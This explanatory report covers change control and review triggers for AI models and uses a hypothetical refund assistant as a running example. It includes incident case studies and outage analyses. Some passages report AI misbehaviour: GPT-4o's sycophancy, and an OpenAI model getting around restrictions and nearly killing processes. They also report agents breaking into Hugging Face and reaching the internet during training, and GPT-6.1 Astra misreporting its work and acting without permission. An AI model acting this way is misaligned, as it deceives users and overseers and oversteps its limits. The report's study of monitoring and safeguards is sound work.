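Change control plans suit products with narrow tasks better than they suit AI assistants. The manufacturer of a program that looks for tumours in X-rays can compare the program's results with confirmed diagnoses. An assistant can write almost anything, so its plan protects customers only against the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to test for.

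### Triggers based on size

Regulators tend to measure a change by the computation used to make it, because a developer knows this figure before training starts and cannot easily dispute it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take this approach for general-purpose models, the kind behind most assistants. A company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model itself if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the riskiest class and one third of 10²³ for the rest.

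Hardly any user of a model will reach this threshold. For a given model, the computation used in training is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Suppose the original training covered 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the electricity company fine-tunes the model on 10,000 customer chats of 1,000 tokens each, three times over. The fine-tuning would cover 30 million tokens, and the company would need more than 160,000 times as much to reach the threshold of 5 trillion.

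The threshold therefore exempts thousands of small firms from duties designed for model makers, which seems sensible. But it doesn't measure safety, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier show, and new tools and prompts require no training.

The Commission treats the original provider differently. Any change that provider makes to the model after the main training run, however large, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's duties continue throughout that lifecycle, but an electricity company whose assistant suddenly behaves differently can't assume that the model is legally new.

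AI companies have used size triggers in their own policies too. They measured effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three times the computation with methods three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. Anthropic decided in October 2024 to do a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set its trigger at a doubling, and Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase.

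If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, OpenAI would reach these triggers about every four months, Anthropic every eight and Google DeepMind every ten. The three companies were watching for similar dangers, so the different intervals suggest they were largely guessing. Anthropic had also wanted a sixfold margin between the models it tested and the point of danger, but dropped it because, it admitted, the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure.

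### Triggers based on time

Reviewing on a fixed schedule avoids having to judge which changes are important. It also catches unannounced supplier changes and the combined effect of many small edits. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from later training, even if effective compute had not grown fourfold.

The interval between evaluations was previously three months. Anthropic reported that it finished one round three days late, and said the delay let its staff test the model's abilities more thoroughly. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The three-day delay did no harm, and less frequent but more careful testing may well be better. But the episode also shows a limit of voluntary deadlines, since a company that misses one can then extend it.

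A fixed review interval becomes less strict when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it grows ninefold in six months. A trigger based on the size of the increase would then come due sooner, which is a good reason to use both and act on whichever comes first.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic no longer uses compute to trigger a review. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and some internal ones as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date might not be covered for almost seven months. But Anthropic publishes a system card, a shorter document on a model's abilities and risks, with new models, and it has additional triggers for the most important cases.

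### Triggers based on capability

Other triggers depend on what a model can do. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, either because the model might work against its developers in a high-stakes setting or because it might automate AI research. The policy gives no number for "significantly".

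A trigger of this kind tracks the danger itself rather than a rough proxy such as computation. Anthropic has also argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger too early. The drawback is that someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and in 2026 this became very difficult for one of Anthropic's thresholds.

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but added that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it liked. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It is much easier to compare a new model with an existing one than with a line that no model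 has yet crossed.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The threshold is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research, and the company concedes in its change log that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, partly disagreed with Anthropic's assessment after examining confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

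Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing, which based this claim on the future models Anthropic expected and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, dated the day before, stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. A trigger should therefore specify whether it applies to a product or to a trend. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the company was considering another update of its policy.

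A trigger's usefulness also depends on the action it requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version softened this promise. A model above the research threshold now requires a review by outside experts if the public Risk Report omits important information, and Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI develops.

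The softer arrangement may make honest announcements more likely, since a company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold if the consequences for it are small. But the same announcement provides less protection than it would have under the old policy.

California law relies on developers' own judgement of which changes count. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the largest models must publish a report before or when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The public can therefore compare companies' definitions, but a company with a lax definition complies as long as it publishes and follows it.

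In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria and gave scores from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the failure to specify the capability level at which the company would pause development. SaferAI graded what the companies had written, so a low score does not prove that a company tests its models badly. But without a written threshold, outsiders can't tell when the company should have paused.

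### Light checks that lead to full ones

Capability triggers, which require review when a model becomes significantly more capable, are partly circular because a developer has to test the model to find out whether they apply. Some testing is therefore always needed, and the trigger can only affect how thorough it must be.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by using two levels of assessment. Its chapter on safety and security is for providers whose models pose systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones, and providers sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.2, they run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They define these points themselves and have to justify them. The examples include:

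- time and the amount of training computation
- stages of development
- the range of people who have access
- the computation that the model spends on each answer
- affordances, meaning what the model is able to do in its surroundings, for instance through a new tool

Providers also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If any of this raises concerns, they extend the assessment or carry out a full one. In a full assessment, they identify and analyse the risks, decide whether these are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. They can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

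A provider must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and again under the conditions in Measure 7.6. That measure covers the Model Report, in which the provider explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. Such grounds can include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model. If the provider makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

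An invented example shows the advantage of two levels of review. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year, two of them dangerous, and a full assessment costs 100 times as much as a light test. The light test detects 90% of dangerous changes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The developer runs 50 light tests and six or seven full assessments a year, for about one seventh of the cost of fully assessing every change. On average, the light test misses one dangerous change every five years. If it detected only half of the dangerous changes, it would miss one every year, so developers should occasionally run a full assessment on changes that passed the light test.

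### Changes of use and incidents

A system can become riskier without any change to its software. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that uses a general-purpose assistant to filter job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists other ways to take on a provider's duties, such as building an agent for performance management or putting one's own brand on another firm's high-risk system. A related trigger in OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies when the company significantly changes how it offers an existing model, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it.

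A change of use is probably the most relevant trigger for companies that rent their models, because they control little besides the use. It is also hard to apply to a general assistant. Schnurr describes personnel staff who rank candidates themselves but have an assistant summarise the CVs or compare the candidates' skills, and he finds it unclear whether this counts as a high-risk use. There is no earlier conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. If the law set a low threshold, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems.

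Agents that choose their own steps make the question harder, since they may take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines count several connected AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

The refund assistant could similarly drift into a new use. Suppose the sales team notices that the assistant's chat summaries mention customers' money problems, and starts reading them before offering anyone payment by instalments. None of the technical triggers would detect this, because no engineer has edited anything. The company would have to ask each department from time to time what it uses the assistant for.

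Incidents are the best evidence that an earlier assessment was wrong. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* also have to reconsider their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses, including those involving other companies' similar models, suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. The electricity company could adopt this practice with little effort by reviewing its payment tool whenever another firm reports that its assistant has paid customers twice.

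But an incident trigger works only after somebody has noticed the problem, and usually after it has harmed someone. The *Code* warns that the relevant information is often scattered, and that some may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of the incident. A company therefore has to keep records from the start. It should also count near misses, such as a wrong payment that the guard blocked, because they are more frequent than real losses and cause no loss themselves.

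### Four changes to the refund assistant

The electricity company plans to add a sentence to the system prompt, move to a new model version, raise the refund limit from 200 to 500 euros and offer the assistant in Polish. The assistant is probably not high-risk, so the second column of the table assumes a version that also judges customers' creditworthiness.

| Change | Substantial modification, if the assistant were high-risk? | Would it trigger a review by the model's provider? |
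|---|---|---|
| New sentence in the prompt | Usually not, but possible if it unlocks a new ability or weakens a safeguard | No |
| New model version | Yes, if it affects compliance and the first assessment did not plan for it | Only a light test, unless the model's capabilities or risks have changed materially |
| Higher refund limit | Possible, if the risk assessment relied on the 200-euro limit | No |
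| Polish | Unclear; the purpose is the same, but accuracy may differ between groups of customers | No, if the provider already offers the model in Polish |

The electricity company does no training of its own, so none of the four changes makes it a provider under the one-third rule. For the assistant as it actually exists, none of the rules described here requires the company to review anything. The provider's review of the new model tests whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, so a model could pass it and still send refunds to the wrong account.

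The company therefore needs its own triggers for review, and it can't base them on technical changes alone. To raise the refund limit, an engineer changes one number in the payment guard, which takes a minute and leaves the model untouched. But a wrong payment of 480 euros costs 500 euros, including 20 euros for handling the complaint, whereas the earlier calculation assumed a cost of 200 euros for a payment of 180. Under the cost rule, the assistant now needs a confidence of 0.996 instead of 0.99 before it pays. The daily limit of 6,000 euros also covers only 12 refunds of the maximum size, down from 30, so on a busy day the guard may stop all payments by noon. The company has to reconsider the confidence threshold and the daily limit before it raises the refund limit.

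Adding Polish affects nearly every safeguard. The fixed emergency warning depends on listed terms such as "shock", which customers writing in Polish will not use. The company calibrated its confidence scores on requests in other languages. Its safety filter may miss a threat in Polish, its backup model may be weaker in Polish than the main one, and the clerk who checks 20 refunds a day may not be able to read the conversations. The company should treat a new language as a new use and repeat the full review, starting with the emergency messages.

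## Incident reports: faulty updates, rollbacks and withheld releases

When the electricity company writes its review triggers, it can learn from changes that caught the model developers unprepared. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published incident reports about updates that passed or bypassed their checks and then made an assistant worse. The usual remedy is a rollback to the earlier version. In 2026, OpenAI also suspended a model that its own staff were using and withheld another before its public release.

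### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the last stage of training, the company scores sample answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

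Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before release said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and launched the new version.

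The trial with users was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI judged trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training the model. A model that has learned to please people may do well in such a trial *because* of the fault. Similarly, if the refund assistant started giving in to customers who insist they are owed 150 euros, its ratings would probably rise.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

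Afterwards, the company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures look good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an opt-in trial phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointing out that the company's published guidelines for its models already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had the rule but no launch test for it. Fortune also reports a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who compared the system prompts from before and after the rollback and blamed the differences. His comparison can't establish the cause, because OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday as a remedy and he would have found differences in any case.

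### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has retrained it or edited its prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a drop in the quality of its Claude models to three faults in the systems that run them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
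- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- In the same week, engineers rewrote the code that picks the next word and removed an old workaround that they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable word.

Anthropic's normal review consists of benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. The tests did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August,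 nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose, using invented success rates, that 95% of answers from the right servers are correct, but only 85% from the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the overall rate falls from 95% to 94.92%. By the formula for comparing two versions, the company would need more than a million test requests per version to detect the drop. If it sorted the results by type of server, about 140 requests for each type would be enough.

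The 0.8% figure also understates how many people were affected. About 30% of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the incident. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September and the new code for choosing words between 4 and 12 September. It could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. The routing fix was ready on 4 September and reached the last cloud platform by 18 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status page entry, reported no ongoing issues on 12 September, although a tiny share of requests through Google's cloud were still misrouted until 16 September.

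The company has since built tests that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones. It promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to develop tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### Changed instructions to Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt without permission, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but in its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the company concedes that the process was circumvented. Users and journalists noticed quickly because the replies were public. By the next day, xAI had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

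xAI then published Grok's prompts, promised additional checks so that employees could not skip the review, and announced a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or how that person got past the review. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, so whatever it did after the first incident did not prevent a second.

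Less than two months later, Grok published antisemitic posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July, to code that runs before the chatbot, had revived outdated instructions. These made Grok easily influenced by the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off. xAI had promised a monitoring team, but it thanked users for identifying the problem, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It then deleted the old code and restructured the system.

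Switching Grok off was a suitable fallback, since hardly anyone needs an immediate reply from it. But the checks xAI had announced in May covered employees' edits to the prompt, and in July the instructions arrived through a code update. A better trigger would be a change in the fixed part of the text that the model finally receives, however the software assembles it. The electricity company's software could compare that part with the last approved version and stop payments if they differ.

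### Claude Code in spring 2026

The closest recent parallel is a drop in the quality of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the drop to three changes in the product, with no change to the models themselves.

| Date | Change | Result of the review | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default amount of reasoning lowered from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Users found the assistant less intelligent | 7 April |
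| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted when a user returns after more than an hour | Passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the assistant forgot why it had started something | 10 April |
| 16 April | System prompt limits text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needs more | No regression in several weeks of internal testing | Worse code | 20 April |

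Again, users noticed first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they used.

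*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April. By then, Anthropic had undone the first two changes but had not yet explained them. It made the third change on 16 April. The developer Willison (2026) concluded from the company's report that the complaints were based on real problems.

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, and users could have set the reasoning back to high. Anthropic added several notices to remind them of this, but most kept the default. An option that people must find and select is therefore a weak fallback. For the third change, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they reversed the change immediately. The company could have run these tests before the release.

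Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model after every edit to Claude Code's system prompt. It plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the assistant less capable, and it wants more employees to use the public version. These remedies resemble those of 2025, which did not prevent another case in which users noticed the problem first. The earlier remedies may still have helped, because this time the company could immediately rule out its servers as the cause.

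Anthropic also had its own models review the code that contained the deletion bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. A test on one known bug doesn't show how many others such a review would catch.

### A pause during internal use

In these cases, the developer acted only after the public had used the faulty version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a new model that the company stopped at an earlier stage, after giving some of its employees access. The model can work on a task for hours or days, and OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal how it behaves over such long periods. Unlike earlier models, which gave up at a restriction, it sometimes kept trying and found a way around it.

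OpenAI noticed because it was monitoring this limited use, and it paused access. It does not say how long after the first incident it did so. No customers depended on the model, so employees could go without it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.

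To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company rated every action they missed as minor. However, OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model may not repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. One of the "minor" cases involved a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a company that grades near misses by their actual damage will underestimate how serious some of them are.

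Limited access returned some weeks before the report, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since then. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* recounts that in the same summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August, when it had met new safety and security requirements. By September, OpenAI also required its most advanced models to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as people intend, before employees could use them.

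### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help and gave up less often. But in internal tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without the user's permission, according to Mint. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

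The fallback was to leave GPT-6 Astra in service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved on to later models and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The scrapped model's faults therefore never reached the public, and the decision delayed OpenAI by some weeks.

OpenAI had promised this kind of decision after the sycophancy case. In 2025 it let good average results outweigh a warning about behaviour, and in 2026 it did the opposite. But the 2026 warning was also much stronger, since measured regressions are harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is slightly off. Outsiders also cannot check how strict the standard for release was. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI's chief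 executive had joined calls for a slowdown. A company in that position also has something to gain from being seen to hold back a model.

### Slow detection and quick reversal

The five reports on released products cover nine faulty changes. Only one, the GPT-4o update, involved a newly trained model. The others were changes to servers, settings, prompts and ordinary code, so a review trigger based on training computation would have missed them. The table shows how long each change was in service.

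| Change | Time until the developer reversed or fixed it | Who noticed first, by the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days, plus 1 day for the rollback | OpenAI's monitoring, including user feedback |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days, and up to 2 weeks more on other platforms | Users |
| Wrong characters in Claude's answers | 8 days | Users |
| Claude's most probable word discarded | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | Users |
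| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | 1 to 2 days | Users |
| Grok's outdated instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | Users |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 34 days | Users |
| Reasoning deleted in Claude Code | 15 days | Users |
| Shorter answers in Claude Code | 4 days | Users, then a broader test |

Developers usually reversed a change within about a day of deciding to. Most of the delay came earlier, while they worked out whether anything was wrong and which change had caused it. Grok's faults were brief because anyone could see the offensive replies. When a coding assistant starts forgetting earlier information slightly more often, the fault is much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in its performance.

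The electricity company would have the same difficulty. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests a day and receives 20 complaints. A new fault affects eight requests a day, and half of those customers complain. The daily total rises to 24, which is well within normal variation. The weekly total rises from 140 to 168, and chance alone would produce a total that high only about 1% of the time. If only one affected customer in ten complains, it would take more than five months for the increase to become equally clear.

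Automatic monitoring can be much faster when the company can define the forbidden event in advance. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused the training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. A second payment for the same bill is just as clearly defined, so the refund assistant's payment guard can block it without waiting for a person, but there is no similarly clear rule for detecting a slightly worse explanation of a tariff.

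How much a rollback fixes also depends on what the faulty version has already done. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it could not undo the advice people had received over several days. If an assistant pays wrong refunds for 30 days after a faulty update, restoring the previous version stops further losses, but somebody still has to find and correct the wrong payments already made.

### What the published cases leave out

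The companies chose which failures to describe and do not publish how many updates went well. Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail, and it published both of its reports after weeks of complaints. A company that has published no incident reports may still have had incidents.

The selection also makes tests look worse than they are. When a test stops a faulty update before release, there is usually no incident to report. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception because the company had planned a major launch. The nine failures show that serious faults can remain despite a good test result, but not that pre-release tests rarely work.

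The causes given in these reports are the developers' own findings. Users' complaints can confirm that an assistant got worse, and roughly when. Outsiders can date some changes more exactly by recording a model's word probabilities every hour, as Chauvin and colleagues did. Neither method would reveal whether a reward signal or a system prompt made GPT-4o sycophantic. Anthropic's technical explanations are detailed enough for other engineers to judge whether they are plausible, but xAI's account of its May 2025 incident is little more than a statement that someone broke the rules.

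The electricity company can collect the missing figures for its own assistant. It should log the exact time of every change to the model, prompts, tools and settings, including changes its suppliers announce, and record which version handled each request. When complaints rise, staff can sort them by version. If the log also includes the updates that tests blocked and those that caused no trouble, the company will know after a year how often its review catches a fault before customers do.

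## Outage records and automatic switching between models

A company notices an outage in its assistant sooner than a decline in the quality of its answers. Outages also leave public records, because users complain on tracking websites and providers post updates on their status pages. The electricity company can use these records to estimate how often model providers fail, and sometimes to find out why.

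### What user reports count

Downdetector is a website where people report that an online service isn't working for them. Its owner, Ookla, analysed 3.7 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports (IEEE ComSoc, *Ookla*, 2026). Four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of those 51 days, Gemini seven, Microsoft Copilot three and ChatGPT two (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026).

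Therefore, 43% of the days in that quarter were disruption days for Claude, but it was not down 43% of the time. A disruption day may contain 20 minutes of errors or 20 hours. An outage at 3 a.m. brings few reports, and some people report a service as down when their own internet connection is at fault. NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* also warns that the count does not measure uptime.

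The count can also rise because a service gains users. Suppose a service has a median of 200 reports a day, so a day counts as a disruption if it has more than 2,000. If the number of users increases fivefold, a fault that used to bring 500 reports now brings 2,500 and counts as a disruption, although the service is no less reliable. If Ookla used one median for the whole period, user growth may explain part of the increase.

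The most useful figure for a company that wants a backup would be the number of days on which two services both failed. If disruption days at Claude and Gemini were independent, about three would have coincided by chance in the first quarter of 2026 (39 × 7/90). A much higher number would suggest a shared cause. Broadband Breakfast gives only the total for each service, not how many days they shared, and two disruptions on the same day may be hours apart.

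### What providers' own records add

Providers know how many requests failed but publish only part of this data. In its status entry *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations for Free and Go plans*, OpenAI notes that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error. If a model that handles 5% of all requests is down for seven hours in a month, its own availability falls to about 99%, but the combined figure drops by only 0.05 percentage points.

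The length of an incident is also a poor measure of downtime. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a copy of an Anthropic status entry, records an incident of almost ten hours on 26 and 27 March 2026. It also shows that errors returned to normal nearly three hours before Anthropic declared the incident over. Even while errors were elevated, an unknown share of requests succeeded, so the company can't turn the ten hours into the downtime figure that the availability formula needs.

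The written explanations are more informative. Ookla's analyst Luke Kehoe argues that companies inherit risks from both the cloud and the AI provider's own software, and OpenAI's reports from summer 2026 contain examples of each. On 23 July, a network fault at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services. Two days later, OpenAI caused another disruption with an incompatible configuration update.

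An earlier fault produced signals that could keep software from switching to a backup when it should. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June an overloaded internal service caused it to reject requests to its coding tool Codex with error code 429. This code means that a customer has sent too many requests, but these customers had not. A program that responds to the code as defined will wait and try again instead of switching. Other customers' API requests became slow without necessarily failing, so a trigger that counts only error messages would have missed part of the problem.

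### The outages of 3 September 2026

On a Thursday morning in September, three competing AI services had outages at the same time. The table combines times and explanations from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. SpaceXAI was previously called xAI.

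| Service | Pacific Time | Affected | Explanation from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 6:25 to 9:16 | Mythos and Fable 5 and 5.1; Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5; on the website, the API and other products | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 to about 10:07 | Website, apps, API and Grok on X | Outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 to 8:17, with more errors later | Login, search, images, voice and other functions | Routing error |

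Some reports listed Gemini as a fourth affected service. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that users had complained about Gemini but that Google's cloud records showed no matching incident.

The Memphis failure may explain two of the three outages. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, and the two companies' outages began within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related.

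OpenAI's outage is harder to connect with Memphis. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that the three largest cloud companies recorded no downtime and that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally. The timing was either a coincidence or the result of a shared dependency that nobody has made public.

A rough calculation suggests that coincidence is quite possible. Suppose each provider has 40 two-hour incidents a year, at random times. Incidents at two given providers would then overlap about 0.7 times a year, while all three would overlap only about once a century. But if a single failure in Memphis hit both Claude and Grok, only the overlap with OpenAI would be a coincidence, and a two-way overlap would not be unusual. Real incidents probably overlap more often than this, because engineers make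 most changes during working hours.

ITPro also relays a suggestion from users on X that people who could not reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is conjecture, although the timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra users. A routing error can overload servers without additional traffic. In another outage that OpenAI describes, a configuration change sent far too many requests to a small group of servers for about 40 minutes. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how many requests it received that morning.

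User reports don't help either. According to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Downdetector received more reports about ChatGPT than on any day in over a year, although the routing error lasted only 34 minutes. Pulsetic, which also collects user reports, ranked the services the other way round. Its reports peaked at 185 an hour for Claude but at 11 for OpenAI, according to its *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026).

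If the refund assistant had used Claude as its main model and Grok as the backup, both would have had problems at the same time for 2 hours and 46 minutes that morning. With an OpenAI model as the backup, it might have kept working throughout, because the published accounts list parts of ChatGPT and Codex as affected but not the API, which the company's software would use. "All three were down" was therefore true for people using the chat products, but not necessarily for companies with a backup at OpenAI.

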